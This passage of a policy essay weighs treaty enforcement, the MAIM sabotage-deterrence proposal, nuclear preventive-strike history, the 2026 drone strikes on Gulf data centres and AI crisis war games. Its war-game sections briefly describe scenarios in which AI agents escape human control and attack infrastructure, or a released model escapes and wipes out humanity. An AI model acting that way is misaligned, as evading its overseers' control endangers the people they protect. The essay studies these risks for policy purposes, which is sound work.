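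Under the MIRI draft, the council could order extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger action. Sanctions would probably be far too slow for the hidden run in the example, which has 30 days left after the finding. Scher and colleagues themselves point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. The loss of chip imports suits slower violations, such as the gradual build-up of an undeclared stock.

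Remote shutdown looks like the most useful penalty to prepare in advance. Scher and colleagues mention chips that need regular approval from several governments to keep working, or switches that let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, but their draft includes neither. These controls would not affect smuggled older chips, and a hostile government might use them to cripple an honest rival just before a war. A short delay and a rule requiring a second signature would reduce that danger but make shutdown somewhat slower.

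The threat to resume development is more credible than the threat of sanctions, because a government that has discovered cheating usually wants to protect its own position anyway. In Gan's model, this threat sustains the agreement. It works only while the honest state can still catch up in time, and carrying it out brings back the dangers of the race.

### When MIRI's draft allows force

Scher and colleagues would also let members take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber operations and the seizure of chip clusters to military strikes on AI hardware. A member could act when it had credible evidence that anyone, including a country outside the agreement, was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules or was about to try. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

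The draft limits how a member may use force. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must keep harm to civilians low where practical. The member may not use it to seize territory or change a government. It must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it must stop once the threat is over. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that stays within these limits or treat it as a provocation.

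Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think the threat of force is central to making the agreement work, and that clear conditions make the threat harder to abuse. They call such action pre-emptive self-defence, but most of it would be preventive in the sense used here, and most international lawyers do not accept a right of preventive self-defence.

The larger problem is that a single member can attack on its own reading of the evidence, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. The draft is stricter about inspecting a warehouse, which needs the council's consensus beforehand. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could also veto a finding against itself.

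### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy*, does not need a treaty. It depends on each state knowing that its rivals would sabotage any attempt to dominate them through AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of one could destroy them all.
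2. Rival governments understand this and watch one another's AI projects.
3. They would rather disable a threatening project than wait to see what it produces.
4. Since every government knows this, none will openly try for a monopoly.

The response would begin with espionage, then escalate through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Gradual escalation gives the other side several chances to stop. To keep the system stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that governments discuss which projects they find intolerable, build data centres far from cities, and develop ways to check on one another. They also propose that states avoid hardening AI facilities in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

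The name MAIM recalls Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it. But MAD deters an attack by threatening punishment afterwards, whereas MAIM deters a project mainly by making it likely to fail. Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of MAD, because peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

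Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered several critics in their September 2025 AI Frontiers essay. They accept that MAIM differs from MAD and consider most comparisons between the two unhelpful. They argue that MAIM doesn't need retaliation, or even certainty about who carried out an attack, because the risk of losing the project is enough to deter. They add that it only has to hold for some years, until states can build something more stable.

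### Whether states could see the danger coming

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments could not observe a rival's progress well enough to know when to act. Compute, chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but a new algorithm may matter just as much. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress could also come in a burst too short for spies to report on. At least a dozen American laboratories, many with several sites, are developing frontier models.

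Spying could make matters worse. An agent who copies files to find out how advanced a project is may also be stealing the methods, and the victim cannot easily tell which the agent intended.

Arnold distinguishes two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, or it might miss a real breakthrough. Because a missed breakthrough could mean permanent domination, a government that fears one will tend to act on weak evidence. Its rival knows this and so has a reason to attack first.

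Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They argue that governments would be just as blind and afraid if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that the transparency measures they recommend would improve visibility. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the danger. But a doctrine of sabotaging threatening projects also affects how governments respond to a doubtful report. With the error rates used above, about two-thirds of the projects sabotaged after a single alarm would belong to honest states.

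### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that sabotage would achieve much. Cyberattacks alone may not stop a determined state, which could rebuild its data centres, move the work elsewhere or put the most important equipment underground. The threat of sabotage may not be believable either. A US nuclear policy review in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that sabotage was riskier than letting the United States win.

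David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would usually cause only a delay, because developers keep earlier versions of a model and can go back to them after an attack. A delay may not be enough to deter a state that hopes to gain permanent security. The attacker might then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would make uncontrolled escalation much more likely.

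Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI is currently easy to disrupt. Its data centres are hard to hide underground because they are so large and hot, its supply chains are fragile, and most laboratories have weak security. Fixing all this would take time and money that a racing state wants to spend on research. They also argue that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project, because it slows the work and pushes the developer towards less alarming methods.

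Delay could matter more than the critics suggest. If the United States is about six months ahead, a six-month delay would erase its lead, provided China's work continued. But the United States would then have a strong reason to sabotage China's programme in return, and both could harden their facilities until sabotage no longer worked. Hendrycks and his co-authors ask states to avoid this hardening, while Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller recommend making AI industries more resilient, and a government cannot do both at the same sites.

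### Where to draw the line

A threat deters only if the other side knows roughly what will trigger it. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs design the next generation of AI without human help. Abecassis thinks that line comes too late. A recursion might go so fast that nobody could respond. It may also have no clear beginning, because AI already helps researchers and will help them a little more each month, so a state could cross the line in steps too small to justify an attack.

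He also finds the argument circular. Under MAIM, states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja cite forecasts that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with one. Laws often rely on vague words such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. Governments could clarify their limits through talks and, if talks failed, use a small act of sabotage to show the other side that it had gone too far.

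The legal comparison is weak, because courts decide what "reasonable" means, but no court can decide for both Washington and Beijing what counts as a recursion. The nuclear example may even count against MAIM, because if an unclear American threat has deterred large cyberattacks on the power grid, it may also deter large cyberattacks on data centres. A state can send a message through sabotage only if the victim knows who did it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that MAIM works without attribution.

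Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Outsiders can see these activities more easily, and an attacker would have more time. The MIRI draft, which Abecassis co-wrote, sets its limits at about that point. But earlier limits require states to give up more. A ban on recursion would leave nearly all of today's AI industry alone, while a ban on large clusters would close much of it. States are therefore most likely to accept the limits that rivals are least able to monitor.

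### The danger of a hair trigger

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, think MAIM could make war more likely. Nobody would know when a rival's programme had become dangerous, so each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, and the result could be what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also point out that a state gains little by giving in, because halting its own programme sets it back about as much as losing the programme to sabotage.

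Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state could give up a recursion and continue with safer work, so giving in would harm it less than an attack would. This holds if the attacker has made the limit clear and, once the other side respects it, stops instead of finding new projects to object to.

MAIM could also fail because too few people know about it. *Against racing to AGI* compares it with nuclear deterrence, where there is always someone who hasn't been told. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect such a balance to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a state has to sabotage. Even if it lasted for years, each state would want AI that strongly favoured its own side and policed its rivals, which might make the systems more likely to seek power.

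Delaney, who supports further work on MAIM, estimates in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that it has about a 25 percent chance of slowing AI as intended if the United States leads. The estimate combines three probabilities: a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then attack effectively enough to delay the American programme by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down.

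The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), which is the outcome most likely to lead to a major war. For every three cases in which the threat produces a slowdown, there would be about two in which it leads to attacks but no slowdown. These are one analyst's guesses, but they make MAIM look like a poor plan, even to someone who finds its logic convincing.

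### Whether a treaty makes threats safer

Governments may prepare to sabotage each other's AI whether or not a treaty exists. A treaty could make this less dangerous by replacing the vague standard of "a threatening project" with violations that inspectors can check, such as an undeclared cluster or a training run above the limit. States would know what to avoid, and an accused state would get a chance to explain before anyone acted. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the ability to sabotage could also help a treaty, since wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless they have some means of stopping a violation. Delaney thinks a lasting balance would depend on verification, because without it each side would feel pressure to break out first.

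A treaty can make an attack easier to justify. A government that already wanted to damage its rival could present a small or doubtful breach as proof of a secret bid for superintelligence. Under the MIRI draft, it would need only "credible evidence" that the rival was about to start one. It could also remind other members that they had promised not to retaliate.

That promise could be especially dangerous. In the same example, halving the losses an attacker expects would lower the break-even chance of domination from 33 percent to about 17 percent, and a single alarm could then be enough to prompt an attack. A nuclear power might well retaliate anyway if its data centres were attacked, in which case the attacker would have started a war by relying on a broken promise.

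A treaty would be less useful as a pretext for an attack if it defined violations in detail but authorised no force. States would keep whatever right of self-defence they already had under the UN Charter, and would have to justify any attack on those grounds. If negotiators insisted on a clause about force, they could require an inspection and a finding by experts from countries allied with neither side before anyone invoked it. Supporters of the MIRI draft would object that this takes too long. In the hidden-run example, the inspection and finding took 12 days of a 20-day response, so the delay is acceptable if detection is early and the limit is well below the danger level. If the breakout time were only a few weeks, a state might not wait for any procedure.

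## Testing the claim against history and war games

History can help show whether a worried government would wait for inspectors. Nobody has yet attacked a rival's AI programme to stop it, but states have bombed nuclear programmes or come close, sometimes while inspectors were working there. Officials and researchers have also acted out AI crises in war games.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions from 1941 to about 2012 on which states targeted nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks came during wars already under way. The cases below are the most relevant to inspection, though some ended without an attack.

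| Case | What inspectors could check | What the possible attacker believed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Nothing | China would soon have a bomb | No attack |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Nothing | A hostile neighbour was building up its new arsenal | No attack |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | The Osirak reactor | Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs | Israel destroyed it |
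| United States and North Korea, 1994 | Some sites, where they found irregularities | North Korea was working on a bomb | A deal, after Washington considered a strike |
| United States and Iraq, 2003 | Almost any site they chose | Iraq was hiding banned weapons | Invasion |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Nothing at the reactor, which Syria had not declared | The reactor was for weapons | Israel destroyed it |
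| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | Declared sites, with less access than before 2021 | Iran was getting too close to a bomb | Both bombed Iran |

No inspectors monitored China's nuclear program in the 1960s, yet neither superpower attacked it. President Kennedy's officials considered using tactical nuclear weapons or sending Taiwanese saboteurs. They held back partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, Soviet leaders seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites. Neither government had received any reassurance about China's program, so the likely consequences of an attack explain this restraint better.

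Osirak was different, because France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use and the IAEA was inspecting it. The inspections covered what Iraq was doing with the reactor in 1981, but Israel feared what Saddam Hussein would do with it later. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and India had already used a civilian research reactor to prepare for its first nuclear test. An AI inspector would likewise be unable to verify what a state will later do with its systems.

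In Iraq in 2003, inspectors had far wider access. They had returned in November 2002, and by the following March the IAEA had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Vice President Dick Cheney said publicly that the agency's director was wrong, and the invasion began days later. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, and less than four months of new inspections could not overcome the suspicion this had created. Some American officials also wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found.

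Inspection can even start a crisis. When the IAEA noticed irregularities in North Korea and pressed for special inspections, the government responded by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, then the US defense secretary, later wrote that Washington had been prepared to risk a war. The two sides instead agreed that North Korea would stay in the treaty and receive power reactors, a bargain that held for some years. In January 1993, the United States fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant to punish Iraq for not complying fully with UN inspections, a breach that could not have occurred without an inspection regime.

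Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and its raids on Iraq and Syria helped it remain the only state in the region that does. The raids fit the finding in RAND's study of preventive attack that a state is more likely to strike to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

### Iran before and after the strikes

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is the best candidate for a monitoring regime that prevented an attack. Israel's prime minister had said in 2012 that his country could not wait much longer, and President Obama had kept a military option open. Under the agreement, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted unusually close monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. No country bombed its nuclear sites while all the parties kept to the deal.

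Inspectors may deserve only part of the credit. The agreement also shrank Iran's uranium stock and lengthened its breakout time, and bombing would have wrecked a deal that Washington wanted to keep. The United States withdrew in 2018, even though the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran later exceeded the limits and cut back monitoring, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its facilities. Good verification did not protect the agreement from a change of president, which is the type-shift problem that Patell and Guest describe.

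Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the strikes. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began and had to cancel, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The scheduled inspection did not delay the attack, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

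Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. But Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA puts that stock at 440.9 kilograms, which could be enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 it had not checked Iran's for 17 months. Since the strikes, it has inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

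The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the sites hit in that war included nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November, Iran told the IAEA that monitoring talks could not proceed while the American president was threatening more attacks. Iran also complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and insisted that the agency keep what it learns confidential, Associated Press reported.

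The attackers have therefore set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they now know less about what it still has. Something similar happened in Iraq, where UN inspectors left just before American and British bombing in December 1998 and stayed away for almost four years. Their absence contributed to the presumption of guilt that preceded the 2003 invasion. If a state bombed a rival's data centres, the rival would probably expel any inspectors too. The attacker would then have to guess whether copies of the model had survived, which could make a second attack more likely.

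### What the statistics leave out

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. A history of violent conflict between the two states was one of the main predictors. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

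The estimated effect of violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such a result, but the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.9 to 4.8 on the model's scale. A later team reran the analysis using Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same figure. This confirms the calculation but not the historical judgements behind it, such as when a plan counts as serious.

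The result on retaliation seems inconsistent with Fuhrmann's own account of why the United States did not attack China and North Korea. The difference may arise because the dataset includes both plans and actual strikes. The threat of retaliation might not stop a frightened government from planning a strike but could still stop it from carrying it out.

None of these results measures whether inspections prevent attacks, and simply comparing inspected with uninspected states would be misleading. Suppose ten suspected states each have a 40 percent chance of being attacked, nobody would attack the other 90, and thorough inspections would halve the danger to a suspected state. If inspectors visit only the suspected states, about two of those ten will be attacked and none of the other 90 will. Inspections will look dangerous, although they prevented about two attacks. If inspectors visit only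 the trusted states, about four uninspected states will be attacked and no inspected ones will, so inspections will look effective although they prevented no attacks.

Both kinds of selection affect the nuclear record. Dozens of countries with inspected reactors have never been attacked, but most had no enemy that wanted to attack them. The most intrusive inspections took place in Iraq and Iran, whose enemies were already considering force. Successes are also harder to find than failures. If a clean inspection report persuaded a leader to drop the idea of an attack after a single meeting, historians may never hear of it.

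The cases rule out the claim that inspections are enough to prevent an attack, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that inspections help when they come with real limits and the possible attacker is willing to be persuaded.

### Data centres hit in the Gulf

Until 2026, there was little evidence of how data centres would fare in a war. On 1 March, the day after the second war with Iran began, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and an explosion nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute described this as the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (one of the very largest), according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments.

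Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so customers can keep working if one fails. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. This backup works well against fires and power cuts, which rarely affect two zones on the same day, but an attacker can choose to hit several.

Six months later, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). An AI developer with a copy of its model elsewhere could lose months of computing capacity but keep the model, so the attack would only delay the project, as MAIM's critics expect of sabotage.

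The strikes are weaker evidence about motives. Some of the analysts Kahn cites linked the strikes to AI's growing strategic role, but there is no public sign that Iran was trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Iran was already at war, so it had less to lose by striking another target. In much the same way, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished nuclear power plant at Bushehr in the 1980s as part of a campaign against economic and industrial sites.

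The attack also complicates the proposals for a deliberately vulnerable joint laboratory and for a deposit of American chips abroad. Iran is not a great power, yet its drones put large data centres out of action for months. It would be difficult to protect a shared site from everyone except the states meant to be able to threaten it.

### RAND's crisis exercises

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players advise the US president during a simulated AI crisis. RAND's Rich Girven reports that it has run the exercises 52 times, using nine scenarios, to prepare for such crises and not to predict them. Each exercise lasts two hours and involves ten to 16 players. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the players acted as senior members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator acted as the national security adviser.

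*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a war game with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. In the first turn, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attack was carried out by AI agents that have escaped human control and are spreading around the world.

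The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and favoured a forceful response to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. Fear of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive choices.

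This is the most direct support for an incident channel in any of these exercises. If Beijing could quickly show that an attack did not come from its government, it might prevent an American mobilisation. But the players wanted to identify the attacker themselves, which a denial from China would not have let them do. Shared technical evidence, such as records of where an AI agent was running, would probably be more useful than a phone call. The players also identified steps that made sense whoever was to blame, including protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

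A second scenario comes closer to the motives for preventive war. In Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, players learn that China has launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Across six runs, players who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action and were more willing to bypass normal government procedures. Players more worried about safety were willing to accept a smaller lead over China in exchange for an understanding with it.

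Players in both camps had to judge whether the technical claims were true. Inspectors could have helped, but a report confirming that China was 12 months from AGI might have strengthened the case for aggressive action.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is an older game in which the rivals play against each other. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games held between 2020 and 2024. Typically, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team secretly picks up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", which shows the prerequisites for each technology. The facilitator then reveals and resolves all the moves together, and tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

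Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in war games, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Teams often reached international agreements, but these were not always robust. These findings come from the recollections of three senior facilitators, not from a count of moves, so they don't show how often an agreement prevented an attack.

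In a game in Paris that TIME observed, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The moderator supplied that link, and no Chinese player had to decide to invade. No team spent anything on safety, and in the game's 2027 one of them released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe. The model escaped and wiped out humanity. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* notes that the rules reflect the designers' belief that powerful AI is coming soon and is probably dangerous. The game's creators admit that it is a flawed tool for prediction, and the moderator in Paris wanted above all to convey urgency.

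The RAND exercises have a different weakness, which is that everyone plays on the American side. They can show how an American official might react to a disclosure or an alarm, but not whether Beijing would believe the answer. Players in any game also know that nobody will die if they choose war. Governments have run more realistic exercises in secret. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that officials began planning for AGI in 2022 and played out American and Chinese moves against each other, but the details are classified.

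Game designers could test a regime directly by running one scenario many times and giving only half the groups an incident channel or an inspection report. If the measure cut the share of groups that chose to attack from 40 to 20 percent, designers would need about 80 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Those 160 runs would be about three times as many as RAND has held across all nine of its scenarios.

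### How far nuclear history applies to AI

An AI programme offers more targets than the nuclear programmes that Israel destroyed in 1981 and 2007. Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility, and neither was about to build a bomb. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* estimates that the United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related sites. A nuclear programme also passes recognisable milestones, such as enriching enough uranium for a bomb, so an attacker has some idea of how long it can wait, whereas an AI programme may give no such warning.

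The most important difference is that the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Nearly every strike in Fuhrmann's survey targeted a state without them. The exception is Iraq's Scud missile attack on Israel's Dimona nuclear plant during the 1991 Gulf War, which missed. Fuhrmann still rejects the idea that attacks on nuclear-armed states are hard to imagine. He points out that some Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, that Moscow considered attacking China in 1969, and that Libya looked for partners to bomb Dimona in 1981.

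None of those three ideas led to an attack, which is encouraging but proves little. Even if the chance of attack had been 63 percent each time, all three would pass without one about one time in 20. The reasons no attack happened also varied, and Libya, for instance, couldn't find a partner.

India and Pakistan may be the most useful precedent for two nuclear-armed rivals. In the 1980s, Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January, even after renewed fighting. Neither side checks the other's list, and their nuclear weapons, rather than the agreement, may be what protects the sites. Still, the arrangement shows that bitter rivals can tell each other where important targets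 are without provoking an attack, at least when each can retaliate.

The record of attacks on non-nuclear states applies more closely to countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which want to host large AI data centres but have no nuclear weapons. Their main protection would be an ally's promise to defend them. American ownership did not protect Amazon's buildings from attack in March 2026, although the United States was already at war with the attacker.
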